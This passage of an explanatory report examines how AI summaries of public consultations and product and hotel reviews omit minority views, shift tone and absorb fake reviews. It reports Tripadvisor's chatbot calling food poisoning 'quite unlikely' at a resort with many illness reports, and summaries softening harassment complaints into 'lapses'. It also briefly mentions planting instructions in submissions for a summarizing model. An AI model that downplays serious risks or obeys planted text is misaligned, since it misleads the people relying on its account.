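| Self-declared | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| Self-declared | AI | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Unusual text | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Unusual text | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Unusual text | All ten, 300 opinions each | 0.036 | 0.29 |
| Random group | Control | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.01 to 0.02 |

The 0.08 figure is the largest gap for any model, while the figures for unusual text are averages. Even so, it amounts to less than two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale. Most of the other gaps are closer to a quarter of a point, as if one person in four had given a rating one point lower. The gaps are modest but consistent, since every model had one in the self-declared comparison. When the team extended the search for unusual text to all ten questions, the gaps for individual models ranged from 0.031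 to 0.040.

As a control, the team drew random groups in the same proportions as the minority and the rest. The gap between these random groups almost disappeared, which shows that the original gaps don't come from comparing a small group with a large one.

However, the control can't show how large a gap a good summary would produce. The outlier method selects opinions because they resemble few others, so even a summary that gives every view its proportional space will resemble them less than it resembles the other opinions. Readers of a short summary may not need to know about the kombucha. A fairer baseline would be the gap for summaries that careful people wrote from the same opinions. The self-declared groups don't have this problem, because people formed them without reference to the text.

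The two definitions also pick out mostly different people. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of opinions in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was 0.090 for tariffs and 0.096 for AI. The team reports intersection rates of 0.018 and 0.026. If these are shares of all 1,000 opinions, and the team flagged a tenth of the AI opinions as unusual, as it did for tariffs, then about 120 people said they held a minority view on tariffs and about 200 said so on AI. Of these people, 18 and 26 also wrote unusual text. Chance alone would produce overlaps of about 12 and 20, so feeling outnumbered is only weakly related to writing something unusual.

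### Why these opinions may be left out

The team's explanation for the large gap on tariffs is that fewer people considered themselves a minority on that question, which may make a model more likely to overlook them. This is plausible, but two questions are too few to test it, and they differ in other ways. For instance, the tariff question has two sides, while the AI question is open-ended.

Their second explanation is that respondents in the self-declared minority often hedged their wording. One was unsure whether tariffs would help or hurt and wanted more data. Many others wrote much the same, but a summary organized around support and opposition has no obvious place for undecided people. Another respondent described AI as somewhere to talk about post-traumatic stress without being judged. This person felt alone, even though many others had mentioned AI as a source of support.

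The team attributes the omission of unusual text to the reasoning in it. For example, many people may support tariffs, but few do so because of their effect on public discussion of race. If the model focuses on the reasons that many supporters give, its summary will include this person's support for tariffs but omit their argument. Most respondents who wrote unusual text did not see themselves as a minority, and they might well be surprised to find their point missing.

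These findings all come from comparing examples. The team did not test whether rewriting hedged opinions in confident words, or adding more copies of an unusual argument, would change the summaries.

The instructions may matter as much as the opinions. The models received a request for an overall summary with percentages instead of absolute numbers. The request didn't mention minority views, so the study measures what models do by default. The length of a summary also affects its fairness. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarize tweets about an allergy drug in one, three or five sentences, the one-sentence summaries were the least fair to men and women and the three-sentence ones the fairest. One sentence has little room to represent two groups, but the five-sentence result suggests that a longer summary doesn't always give the added space to the underrepresented group.

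### Whether the judge causes the gap

DeliberationJudge reads both the opinion and the summary, so a low score could come from how the opinion is worded rather than from anything the summary left out. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gives some reason to suspect this. It tested language models as judges of text that contained phrases expressing confidence or doubt. All of them, including GPT-4o, gave such text lower scores, and they penalized doubt more than confidence. However, the paper did not test DeliberationJudge, and the judges it did test were scoring answers by other models.

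The judge could have learned a similar pattern from its training data. People who feel alone in their views may be reluctant to agree that any summary reflects their perspective. If they also tend to write hesitantly, the judge could learn to predict a low rating from hesitant wording alone. That prediction might accurately reflect how these people react to summaries, but it would not be evidence that the summaries omitted their views. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random group contains the usual mix of hesitant and confident writers.

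A direct test would be to score the minority opinions against a summary that plainly includes them. If they still scored lower than the other opinions, at least part of the gap would come from the judge.

The measured gaps between groups could just as easily be too small. DeliberationJudge's correlation with human ratings of representativeness is only about 0.5, and a model trained to minimize its errors under such noise usually keeps its predictions close to the average, which shrinks the differences between groups. The judge was also trained on summaries of at most 300 opinions, whereas these covered 1,000. On balance, the direction of the finding is believable, because any short text has limited room for rare content, but the exact figures are much less certain.

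### More opinions and larger models

The team's wider benchmark gives little reason to expect that summaries would cover minority views better if models read more opinions or were more capable, although it measures average quality and not minority coverage.

In the benchmark, 18 models summarized samples of 10 to 300 opinions on each of the ten questions. The average score rose until the samples reached about 100 opinions and then levelled off. The team concludes that models fail to make use of larger collections. But a random sample of 100 people already contains nearly all the common views, so perhaps larger samples could add little to a short summary.

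The judge compared each summary only with the opinions in its own sample, so people left out of the sample could not lower the score. The scores therefore do not show that 100 opinions are enough. If 1 per cent of respondents in a very large consultation hold a view, the probability that a random sample of 100 includes none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For a sample of 300 it is about 5 per cent, but the average score would not reflect this difference.

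The rise in scores between 10 and 100 opinions is also strange. Summaries of ten opinions scored worst, although ten should be the easiest to cover completely. The overall score averages all four of the judge's criteria, so a richer summary may score higher even when each person's view takes up less of it.

Differences between the models were small. GPT-5-Mini had the highest overall score, 0.622, followed by GPT-5 at 0.617 and two Claude 4 models at about 0.615. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, had the lowest, 0.550. In rating points, the difference between highest and lowest is roughly that between 4.0 and 3.4. Larger models generally scored higher, but the second-smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's much larger chat model. The gap of 0.036 for unusual opinions is about half the difference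 between the best and worst of the 18 models. Someone with an unusual view would probably gain more than this gap by switching from the worst summarizer to the best, but people with common views would gain from the switch too.

Scores also varied somewhat with the question. Eleven of the 18 models did better on two-sided questions than on open-ended ones. Scores were higher on tipping and on real-name registration for social media, where opinions were concentrated, and lower on internet influencers, where they were scattered. This fits the idea that summaries work best when people repeat one another. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

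### The disputed effect of order

An opinion may also be omitted because of its position in the input. If models gave most weight to the beginning of a long list, late replies would be more likely to be left out, whatever view they expressed.

The abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* lists bias from input order as a risk, both on Stanford's website and in the current paper, and the introduction still includes sensitivity to order among the findings. But in the current results, the team reports no meaningful effect of order. They had GPT-5-mini and a mid-sized Qwen model summarize the first 500 and then all 1,000 of the opinions on tariffs and on AI, and plotted the average representativeness score at each position in the list. The scores fluctuated but did not consistently rise or fall with position.

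The study's results should take precedence over its introduction, but other researchers have already repeated the older claim. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (September 2026) cites the study as having demonstrated sensitivity to order. The test was fairly narrow, with two models and two questions. It would detect a general preference for early or late opinions, but it would be less likely to detect whether shuffling the same list changes which of several rare arguments gets into the summary. The second effect may matter more to the people who made those arguments.

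### Which groups lost out in earlier benchmarks

Before DeliberationBank, researchers mostly studied groups whose labels came with the data, such as star ratings or political parties. Their results for particular models are now out of date, but they cover what happens to the smaller side of a divided set of opinions, which the minority study doesn't.

Li and colleagues tested 13 models in 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1. Their Coverage Parity measure shows which group a model favours on average across a collection of summaries. The table compares the models' range of scores with the score for sentences drawn at random from the sources.

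| Source texts | Mostly overrepresented | Mostly underrepresented | Coverage Parity of the models (0 is best) | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative | Positive | 0.008–0.022 | 0.008 |
| Tweets, by ideology | Left | Centre | 0.003–0.007 | 0.003 |
| Tweets, by stance | Supporters | Opponents | 0.002–0.011 | 0.001 |
| News, by ideology | Right | Left | 0.010–0.023 | 0.005 |
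| News, by stance | Opponents | Supporters | 0.002–0.037 | 0.001 |

The same models favoured the left in tweets and mostly the right in news articles, which suggests that the cause is something about the texts rather than a fixed political preference. The effect in political tweets was small, at most 0.007 compared with 0.003 for random sentences.

When Li and colleagues separated the review sets by majority sentiment for six of the models, almost all of the models favoured whichever sentiment was in the majority. The overall result for reviews seems to contradict this, since most product reviews are positive, but the researchers had balanced their data so that negative, neutral and positive reviews each dominated an equal number of the sets.

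Averaged over the six models, being outnumbered reduced coverage of positive reviews about four times as much as coverage of negative ones (0.061 against 0.014). Where negative reviews dominated, average coverage of positive reviews was 0.034 to 0.077 below the overall level. Where positive reviews dominated, coverage of negative reviews ranged from 0.049 below the overall level to 0.019 above it, with the increase coming from GPT-3.5. This may be because complaints are more specific than praise and so give a model more to write about. The smaller drop for complaints is mildly reassuring for a typical product, where most buyers are happy, but each set contained only eight reviews, and a complaint among thousands may be covered less well.

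In the 2023 tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 underrepresented men and women about equally often, each in around a fifth of its summaries of the tweets about the allergy drug.

### Consultations in 2025 and 2026

Evidence from real consultations is more mixed, mainly because few evaluations cover minority views. The most favourable evidence comes from the Scottish Government's consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, where the Incubator for AI evaluated its tool, Consult. Measured against human reviewers' sorting of responses into themes, Consult's had an F1 score of 0.76. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of assigned themes that were correct with the share of correct themes that the tool found. The errors had a negligible effect on the ranking of themes.

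This is good evidence that Consult gets the broad picture right, but little evidence about how it handles rare views. Consult could miss five of the ten people who raised a theme, and the theme could still keep its place near the bottom of the list.

*When Models Disagree* tested four models on 1,260 public comments from 2016 about a US federal rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Each model labelled every comment as supporting or opposing the rule and named its main argument in one or two words. On a sample of 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models' average accuracy in identifying support or opposition ranged from 92.7 to 95.6 per cent. But they divided up the arguments very differently. GPT-5.4 produced 237 themes on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro 232, while Llama 3.3 produced 162 and Mistral Medium 137.

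Mistral Medium was the most accurate model on stance but made the fewest distinctions between arguments. An agency that chose its model by the usual accuracy test would therefore have picked the one most likely to merge an uncommon argument into a common one. More distinctions are not necessarily better, since a model may list the same argument under two names. As with the unusual supporters of tariffs, the comparison shows only that a model can classify people's positions correctly even though the account of their reasons depends heavily on the choice of model.

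The models also sorted the comments into 17 categories written by nutrition researchers. Cases where the four models chose three or four different categories then largely disappeared. The study's interpretation is that the fixed list suppressed these disagreements without resolving them, because a comment that makes several arguments still has to go into one category. In a separate exercise with 40 comments, a human annotator saw all the models' labels and could revise their own. The revised labels often described the comment in a way that none of the models had. With one annotator and so few comments, this is suggestive at most, but it does mean that using several models doesn't guarantee catching everything.

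People may also go uncounted because of how they write, even if their views are common. Computer Weekly reports a warning from the developers of CAT, a British government tool that also sorts consultation responses into themes. They say a language model may do worse on responses that are in poor English, or that use slang or other language particular to a social group. The warning concerns a possible problem rather than a measured one.

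Software that selects opinions instead of summarising them can also be biased towards the majority. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compared methods for choosing a few contributions to show to participants. Methods that look for consensus could miss minority views, and choosing by engagement covered the range of opinion worst for most selection sizes. The findings held on a second dataset, from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK. So at least part of the problem comes from the goal of finding what most people share, and a better language model would not fix that part.

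Some recent papers mention majority bias without adding evidence for it. For example, *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) states that models overweight majority views when nobody controls the mix of opinions they receive, but it cites earlier work for this claim.

When preparing its national AI strategy, the Canadian government used AI to analyse a public survey and 32 papers and reports from a committee of 28 experts. It published the expert papers, so outsiders could check that part of its summary. The law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared the papers with the official account and found that some experts considered government grants counterproductive because grants shield firms from market discipline. These experts wanted the state to buy from companies instead. The summary Geist examined did not address this argument. He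 also found that the experts agreed much less about how to regulate AI than about the general importance of trust.

Geist also used AI for his comparison, so his reading could have gaps too, but anyone can check it against the 32 documents. Nobody outside government can do the same for the survey, because the government did not publish the more than 64,400 responses to its 26 questions. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* adds that the government has not explained its use of four models, and that its prompts, thresholds for classifying responses and human checks are unclear. Even a 1 per cent threshold could have removed a point that hundreds of people made.

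## How summaries change the tone of opinions

A summary can mention every group of reviewers and still make them sound happier, or less alarmed, than they were. The evidence on which way summaries shift tone looks contradictory. Tripadvisor's summaries scored as more positive than the reviews they came from, while in a laboratory test, language models most often turned positive reviews into neutral summaries. In 2023, sellers on Amazon complained that its summaries exaggerated criticism. The disagreement comes partly from how researchers score tone and partly from real differences between the systems.

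### Tripadvisor's summaries of 905 hotels

Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared Tripadvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 large US cities with 96,630 guest reviews of the same hotels, written between November 2024 and October 2025. They scored every text with VADER, a program that rates sentiment from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive), and calculated for each hotel

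sentiment gap = score of the AI summary − average score of the reviews

The summaries were more positive than the reviews, with an average score of 0.94 compared with 0.71. The average gap of 0.23 was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the gaps. If the gaps followed a bell curve, roughly one hotel in ten would have a summary less positive than its reviews. The summaries' scores also varied less between hotels than the reviews' scores did, which makes a mediocre hotel look more like a good one.

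The gap was larger for hotels with low ratings and for hotels with few reviews. Rating had the stronger effect. Rating, number of reviews, price and city together explained 39 per cent of the variation. The predicted gap peaked at about 2.5 to 3 stars and fell towards zero at five stars. It reached 0.45 for low-rated hotels.

Quan and Shen suggest that training language models to be helpful and agreeable makes them tend toward a positive tone, and that they default to this tone when they have few reviews to work from. Quan and Shen couldn't test either idea directly because they observed only the finished summaries. Their sample may also lack some of the worst hotels, because it includes only hotels with summaries and Tripadvisor withholds summaries for those hotels.

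### What VADER measures

VADER starts from a list of just over 7,500 words, emoticons and slang terms, which ten people rated from −4 to +4. According to the documentation of vaderSentiment, the original software, "okay" is worth 0.9, "good" 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. The program adjusts these values for negation, capital letters, exclamation marks and words such as "very", then adds them up. The version of VADER in NLTK, a software library for language processing, converts the sum S into a score with the formula

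score = S / √(S² + 15)

Each word of praise raises the sum, but the score never passes 1. One "good" scores 0.44, two score 0.70 and six score 0.95. The two averages that Quan and Shen found are therefore about the scores of a text with two "goods" and a text with six. In the documentation of vader-sentiment, a JavaScript version of VADER, a single sentence praising VADER as smart, handsome and funny scores 0.85.

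So length alone can create a gap. Suppose six guests each write one line about a different feature, such as "The staff were good" or "The pool was good". Each review scores 0.44. A summary that lists all six features as good scores 0.95, though it doesn't exaggerate anyone's opinion.

There are ways to reduce this problem, but none is perfect. VADER's rules are designed for single sentences, and vaderSentiment's *Python Code Example* shows how to split longer texts into sentences first. *Towards Dataset-scale and Feature-oriented Evaluation of Text Summarization* (2024) instead divides the total by the number of words. But a summary usually drops the story of the holiday and keeps the adjectives, so even a fair summary would probably have more praise per word than the reviews.

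Averaging mixed reviews causes a second distortion. In the table below, every favourable review scores 0.90 and every critical one scores −0.45. The summary makes six points of praise, each with the same value as the word "good", and adds complaints in exact proportion to the critical reviews. Strong complaints, like "horrible", have a value of −2.5, and mild ones have a value of −1.5.

| Critical reviews | Average score of the reviews | Summary with strong complaints | Summary with mild complaints |
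|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 14% | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

If 14 per cent of reviews are critical, the average score is the same 0.71 that Quan and Shen found, while a perfectly proportional summary scores 0.92. Length and averaging together could therefore account for nearly all of the 0.23 difference. To score 0.71, the summary would need three strong complaints instead of one, which would make a third of its points negative.

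The gap for low-rated hotels is harder to dismiss. When 40 per cent of a hotel's reviews are critical, a summary with strong complaints scores about the same as the reviews, while one with mild complaints scores 0.45 higher. A gap that large suggests that Tripadvisor's summaries leave out complaints or tone them down. The hotels in this calculation are invented, though, and real reviews are messier. The calculation also doesn't explain why hotels with few reviews should have larger gaps, so Quan and Shen's explanation remains reasonable.

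Quan and Shen list their reliance on VADER as a limitation. They repeated the analysis with a different statistical test, with only the latest six months of reviews, and across cities and price tiers. The gap persisted, but every check used the same VADER scores, so any distortion in those scores would affect them all.

VADER could also make the gap look too small. A review that reports mice near the buffet may contain none of the words VADER lists as expressing a feeling, in which case the report of mice doesn't lower the review's score.

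The obvious solution is to have people summarize the same reviews and score their summaries too, so that length and style affect both sets of scores. *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (2024) made a similar comparison using reviews of Amazon products. The human summaries kept the balance of the reviews, while the models' summaries were overly positive and neglected the minority of negative opinions. However, these were older models trained on mostly positive reviews. The result makes inflation by today's systems more plausible but doesn't measure it.

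### Single reviews drift towards neutral

The laboratory test is by Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had four language models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, one text at a time. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each text and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. A framing change occurs when the two labels differ, and

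framing-change fraction = number of summaries with a framing change / number of summaries

The table also divides the changes for reviews by direction, adding up the separate figures that the study gives for each kind of shift.

| Model | Framing change, reviews | Summary more positive | Summary more negative | Framing change, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 21.9% |
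| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 24.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% | 26.2% |

The most common change in the tone of reviews was from positive to neutral. It affected 6 to 7 per cent of the summaries by Llama and GPT-3.5 and 21 per cent of those by Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Alessa and colleagues rightly conclude that models tend to downplay positive sentiment in reviews, but the models also softened criticism, since the next most common change was from negative to neutral. For every model except Phi, summaries were more positive than the reviews about as often as they were more negative. The percentages are shares of all reviews, and most Amazon reviews are positive, so a critical review may even have been more likely than a positive one to be summarized as neutral.

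The interview summaries changed the tone of opinions in a similar way, mostly between negative and neutral. Between 9 and 13 per cent of summaries shifted it from negative to neutral, and 7 to 9 per cent did the reverse.

These fractions include errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with the reviewer's star rating on 92 per cent of 500 reviews. If it made independent mistakes at that rate on the review and the summary, even a perfect summarizer would have a framing-change fraction of about 15 per cent, as high as the figures for the two Llama models. The mistakes are surely not independent, because a review that is hard to classify probably has a summary that is hard to classify too, so they contribute less than that. Judge errors would also produce roughly equal numbers of shifts from neutral to positive and from positive to neutral. The Llama models and GPT-3.5 made about three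 times as many shifts from positive to neutral as from neutral to positive, so at least some of the drift is real.

An example from the study shows that a label can be debatable. A reviewer liked a Samsung tablet's apps and appearance but found the storage too small and the battery weak, and was returning it. The judge labelled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary negative. The summary keeps some of the praise but puts more weight on the faults. Many readers would call that fair, since the reviewer was returning the tablet.

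A neutral label can also describe either a text that mixes strong praise with strong criticism or one that expresses little feeling. VADER has this weakness too. In an example from *CIDER* (2023), someone hates today's weather but is excited about tomorrow's, and VADER scores the sentence as neutral because the two feelings cancel out.

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the published version of the study, reports an average framing-change fraction of 26.42 per cent, up from 21.86 per cent in the earlier version. It also tests whether summaries make people more willing to buy. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists six models for the published version, including Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which the earlier version did not test. All six are now old or small, so the fractions are weak evidence of how often current models change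 a review's tone.

### Attempts to keep the original tone

Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies on the two Llama models and Phi. Fifteen of the remedies apply to summaries, and all 15 reduced framing changes in Phi's summaries of reviews but increased them in the smaller Llama model's.

The simplest of the 15 methods was an instruction to be unbiased and preserve the original sentiment. On reviews, it lowered Phi's fraction from 34.5 to 25.5 per cent but raised the smaller Llama model's from 14.9 to 24.0 per cent. It worked more consistently on news interviews, where it gave the best result for all three models. The improvement there was only about one percentage point, but the instruction takes almost no effort to add.

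Phi's lowest rate of framing changes on reviews, 22.5 per cent, came from having the model explain its choice of words as it wrote and reject any word whose explanation mentioned reversing the sentiment. Summarizing the beginning, middle and end of each review separately did nearly as well, at 22.6 per cent. Both methods greatly reduced framing changes, but Phi still made more of them than either Llama model did without any remedy.

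For the larger Llama model, the most successful method on reviews multiplied the probability of negative words by 0.3 at each step of writing and doubled the probability of keywords from the middle of the review. Framing changes fell from 14.5 to 13.6 per cent, a difference of nine reviews in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The share of summaries that put too much emphasis on the start of the review rose from 7.0 to 18.4 per cent.

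Suppressing negative words is also a risky way to preserve tone, because it can make criticism milder even as it reduces the total number of framing changes. The total can fall because this model's summaries became too negative slightly more often than too positive. In the invented hotel example, the model would be less likely to write the word "ill".

### A possible cause in training

Developers usually refine language models by having people compare outputs and training the model to produce the kind they prefer. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, measured how this stage affects the tone of summaries. They trained two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, on Reddit posts and news articles, and compared their summaries before and after this stage. The variance of the sentiment scores fell by 30 to 40 per cent. Three annotators compared 50 pairs and found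 the later summaries more neutral. This check matters because variance would also fall if all the summaries became equally positive. A different training method, which learns from people's preferences without a separate reward model, reduced the variance by 25 to 30 per cent.

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the flattening mainly to a penalty that stops the model from moving too far from its version before the feedback stage. Relaxing the penalty for emotional words reduced the drift by 18 to 22 per cent, which supports their explanation. But the earlier version was more expressive, so a stronger penalty should preserve more emotion. Instead, the variance fell from 0.210 before the feedback stage to 0.184 after training with the weakest penalty and 0.073 with the strongest. The penalty alone seems unlikely to produce that pattern. The flattening seems real, and it fits the shift towards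 neutral in the single-review test, but its cause is still uncertain.

### When Amazon's summaries exaggerated complaints

In December 2023, four months after Amazon launched its summaries, Bloomberg journalists examined dozens of them. Their report, *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (The Star, 2023), describes several that emphasized complaints from very few buyers.

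| Product | Ratings | Reviews with the complaint | Share of ratings | In the summary's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board game, hard to use | over 500 | 4 | under 1% | Yes |
| Tennis balls, smell | over 4,300 | 7 | about 0.2% | Yes |
| Mason jars, rusty lids | over 3,000 | 16 | about 0.5% | Yes |
| Backpack, cheap straps | 21,315 | over 900 | about 4% | No |

The shares are somewhat too low, because many people leave a rating without writing anything. Even so, the summary left out the most common of the four complaints. The system seems to have estimated poorly how common each complaint was. A consistent bias against products would not explain the omission.

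The complaint about the board game took up about a third of a three-sentence summary. As with the illness in the invented hotel, the summary was too short to mention the complaint in proportion to how many people made it. The wording, "mixed opinions on ease of use", was quite mild, but the complaint's prominence made four people sound like a large group.

Amazon replied that the summaries helped customers and increased sales for sellers, and that it had heard very few concerns. The sellers quoted in the report would benefit from less criticism of their products, and the journalists chose striking examples, so the report can't show how common the problem was. Amazon may have changed the system since the report.

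These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the single-review test, there is no majority to follow, and strong feelings in either direction become milder. Li and colleagues found that a model usually favours the majority when it merges many reviews. The Tripadvisor hotels averaged 4.3 stars, so favouring the majority would make their summaries more positive. Fake praise among the reviews can add to this effect. Amazon's early summaries often ended with a sentence beginning "However", and a regular place for criticism will make complaints prominent even when hardly anyone has them. The direction of the error depends a good deal on the product's design, so a finding about Tripadvisor may not hold for Amazon or a government consultation.

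### The Which? investigation

In July 2026 the consumer group Which? published examples of problems that softened summaries can hide. Its main case was the Riu Palace Santa Maria, a five-star resort in Cape Verde. Tripadvisor's summary praised the "spacious rooms" and "friendly staff", said the restaurants "earn rave reviews", and described the resort's cleanliness as "spotless". When Which? checked the guest reviews in March, it found 102 mentions of food poisoning.

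Which? points out that a mention is not the same as a case, and some of the 102 may be older than the 12 months of reviews that Tripadvisor uses. But between December 2025 and April 2026 alone, guests posted 32 reviews with one or two stars, and in 14 of these they reported that at least one person in their party had fallen seriously ill with food poisoning. One guest said that the resort had served her raw chicken, and another posted photographs of flies and birds in the buffet food. At least 412 holidaymakers who say they became ill after staying there have joined a legal action, and Which? reports seven deaths since 2023. RIU, the hotel company, says that its hotels in Cape Verde follow the strictest international hygiene standards and that outside firms certify them.

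Which? also asked Ollie, Tripadvisor's trip-planning chatbot, about the risk of food poisoning at the resort. The answer was "quite unlikely". This is arguably worse than the summary not mentioning food poisoning, since a user who asks about it has already thought of the danger.

Summaries for other hotels had similar problems. At the Garza Blanca in Cancun, several guests reported falling ill, but the summary praised "immaculate cleanliness". A guest at the Occidental Caribe in the Dominican Republic wrote that her room smelled of sewage and that half of her 68-person wedding party became ill. Tripadvisor's summary for that hotel did mention "inconsistent" cleanliness and "maintenance issues".

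Several reviewers of the Kaia Coracesium, on the Turkish coast, described repeated sexual harassment by male staff, and two said that a staff member had followed their daughters to ask for their social media details. The summary described the service as "friendly", with "lapses" that "a few" guests had noted. "A few" may be an accurate count, but "lapses" is misleading because it could equally describe slow service.

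VADER and the framing-change fraction might not detect this, because both measure whether a text is positive or negative, and "lapses" is still a criticism. A summary of these complaints could still be labeled negative without conveying what made them serious.

For comparison, Which? looked at Google's AI overviews of some of the same hotels. The overview of the Riu Palace included a warning of "potential for illness". When Which? added the island's name to the search, the overview mentioned outbreaks of illness and birds in the buffet areas. For the Britannia International in London, Google reported "filthy" conditions, while according to Tripadvisor's summary, guests often praised the clean rooms.

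The contrast shows that an AI summary can include such warnings, but the comparison isn't quite like-for-like. Google's overview of the Britannia also mentioned that the hotel belonged to one of the worst-rated chains in the country, which suggests that the overview drew on more than guests' reviews of that hotel. Google's model could also have used news reports of an outbreak that Tripadvisor's model never received. The two searches for the Riu Palace produced different results, so what a reader learns from Google may also depend on the exact query.

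Tripadvisor told Which? that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the investigation's premise. It described the summaries as snapshots that don't replace individual reviews, and noted that users can click through to the quotes behind each point. It also said that no review had disappeared and that travellers had the common sense to check AI advice. These points have some merit, but people who already believe a hotel is spotless have little reason to look for reports of illness.

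The company also pointed to its rule of withholding the summary after warnings of incidents such as death or sexual assault. For those incidents, showing no summary is better than showing a cheerful one. But the Riu Palace and the Kaia Coracesium both had summaries, so either the rule doesn't cover food poisoning and harassment or the software failed to recognize them. The rule also does nothing for complaints just below its threshold, which the software summarizes as usual and may describe as "lapses". Readers who find no summary may not realize that a safety warning is the reason.

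The OECD's *Tripadvisor AI Summaries Mislead Travelers, Downplay Serious Hotel Complaints*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, overstates the evidence by saying that the summaries led to actual harm. Which? documented illness at the hotels and omissions in the summaries, but did not report that anyone who fell ill had booked because of a summary.

### Frequency against seriousness

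Tripadvisor explained the omissions by telling Which? that it treats reviews equally whatever their rating and highlights what reviewers mention most often. As a result, it said, serious but relatively rare problems, such as a small number of reports about illness, "may not be identified as a dominant theme". So the system may have worked as designed at the Riu Palace, without favouring positive reviews.

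Counting mentions shows what guests commonly write about, but a traveller choosing a hotel needs to know how it differs from the alternatives. Of the invented hotel's 100 reviews, 46 praise the staff, but this hardly helps anyone choose because guests praise the staff at most decent hotels. Illness is the rarest theme in the table, with only six mentions, yet it is the most informative about this hotel. Suppose that one review in 200 mentions illness at an ordinary hotel. If guests fell ill independently, the probability of six or more such reviews in 100 would be about 1 in 80,000. The real probability is higher because one bad buffet can make many people ill at once, but in that case the six reviews are evidence of an outbreak.

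One way to correct for this is to multiply each theme's number of mentions by a weight for seriousness. The invented hotel's fifth most common theme, cleanliness, has 24 mentions, so illness would need a weight above 4 to replace it in a list of five, and a weight of about 8 to move ahead of the staff to the top. Few parents would object to a weight of 8, which counts one report of food poisoning as much as eight compliments about the staff.

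Which? wanted a handful of critical reviews to appear as a theme in the summary for the Riu Palace. Amazon's sellers might object, since they complained in 2023 that summaries were doing this to their products. Both can be right, because a report that a guest was poisoned deserves more weight than a complaint that a tennis ball smells.

A more serious drawback is that weighting also multiplies the influence of false reports. With a weight of 8, a rival hotel would need to invent only six cases of food poisoning to put illness at the top of the summary.

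## How fake and planted opinions enter the source material

A rival hotel could invent six cases of food poisoning at almost no cost on a review site that doesn't require proof of a stay. Faking reviews on Amazon would cost more, because reviews there are most convincing when the reviewer has bought the product, and sellers have organized a market in which these purchases are refunded. Researchers know more about fake reviews than about other planted opinions, but the same problem arises when someone publishes web pages to get a chatbot to recommend a brand, or submits a contribution to a deliberation that includes instructions for the model summarizing it.

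### The market for five-star reviews

For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), research assistants joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. Between October 2019 and June 2020 they identified about 1,500 products advertised there. A group member buys the product on Amazon, posts a five-star review and then receives a refund through PayPal. For about 15 per cent of products the seller also offered a commission, $6.24 on average. Amazon marks such a review as a verified purchase because the reviewer did buy the product. Sellers also encourage long reviews with photographs.

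Some reviews written in exchange for free products are legitimate. *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*, Gandhi and Hollenbeck's (2023) slides for a talk at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compares the trade in reviews on Facebook with Vine, Amazon's own programme for free products. Vine reviews disclose that the product was free, reviewers get the same reward whether they praise or criticise it, and sellers can't choose the reviewers. In the Facebook groups, reviewers get a refund only if they leave a five-star review, and they often never open the product.

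He and colleagues found 23 of these groups on an average day in 2020, with about 16,000 members and 568 new requests per group. Gandhi and Hollenbeck roughly estimate that up to 4.5 million products a year may be involved. This is probably much too high, because the groups would receive about 4.8 million requests a year at that rate. Nearly every request would have to be for a different product, yet sellers kept recruiting for the average product for 23 days.

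Sellers bought fake reviews mainly for established products. Only 94 of the 1,500 products were in their first month on Amazon, and the products' average rating was already 4.4 stars. After sellers began recruiting reviewers, the average rating of new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5, the weekly number of reviews nearly doubled, and sales grew from about 16 to 20 units a week. The rise in ratings started to fade within two weeks. Once a seller stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star reviews increased by about 70 per cent, presumably because real customers were disappointed.

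Amazon eventually deleted 43 per cent of the reviews of these products, compared with 23 per cent for competing products, so it evidently recognized many of the fakes. But half of the deleted reviews had been visible for more than 53 days. An AI summary written in that time would draw on them, and Amazon would have to regenerate it after the deletions to remove their influence.

### What one fake review costs

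Gandhi and Hollenbeck also worked out how many extra sales a fake review must bring in to pay for itself. The seller refunds the price plus sales tax and PayPal's fee, but gets most of the price back from Amazon as an ordinary sale. The real cost is therefore the cost of making the product, plus the tax, the fee and Amazon's commission. If λ is the share of the price left after production costs, τ the tax rate, f PayPal's fee and c Amazon's commission, then

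break-even sales = (1 − λ + τ + f + c) / (λ − c)

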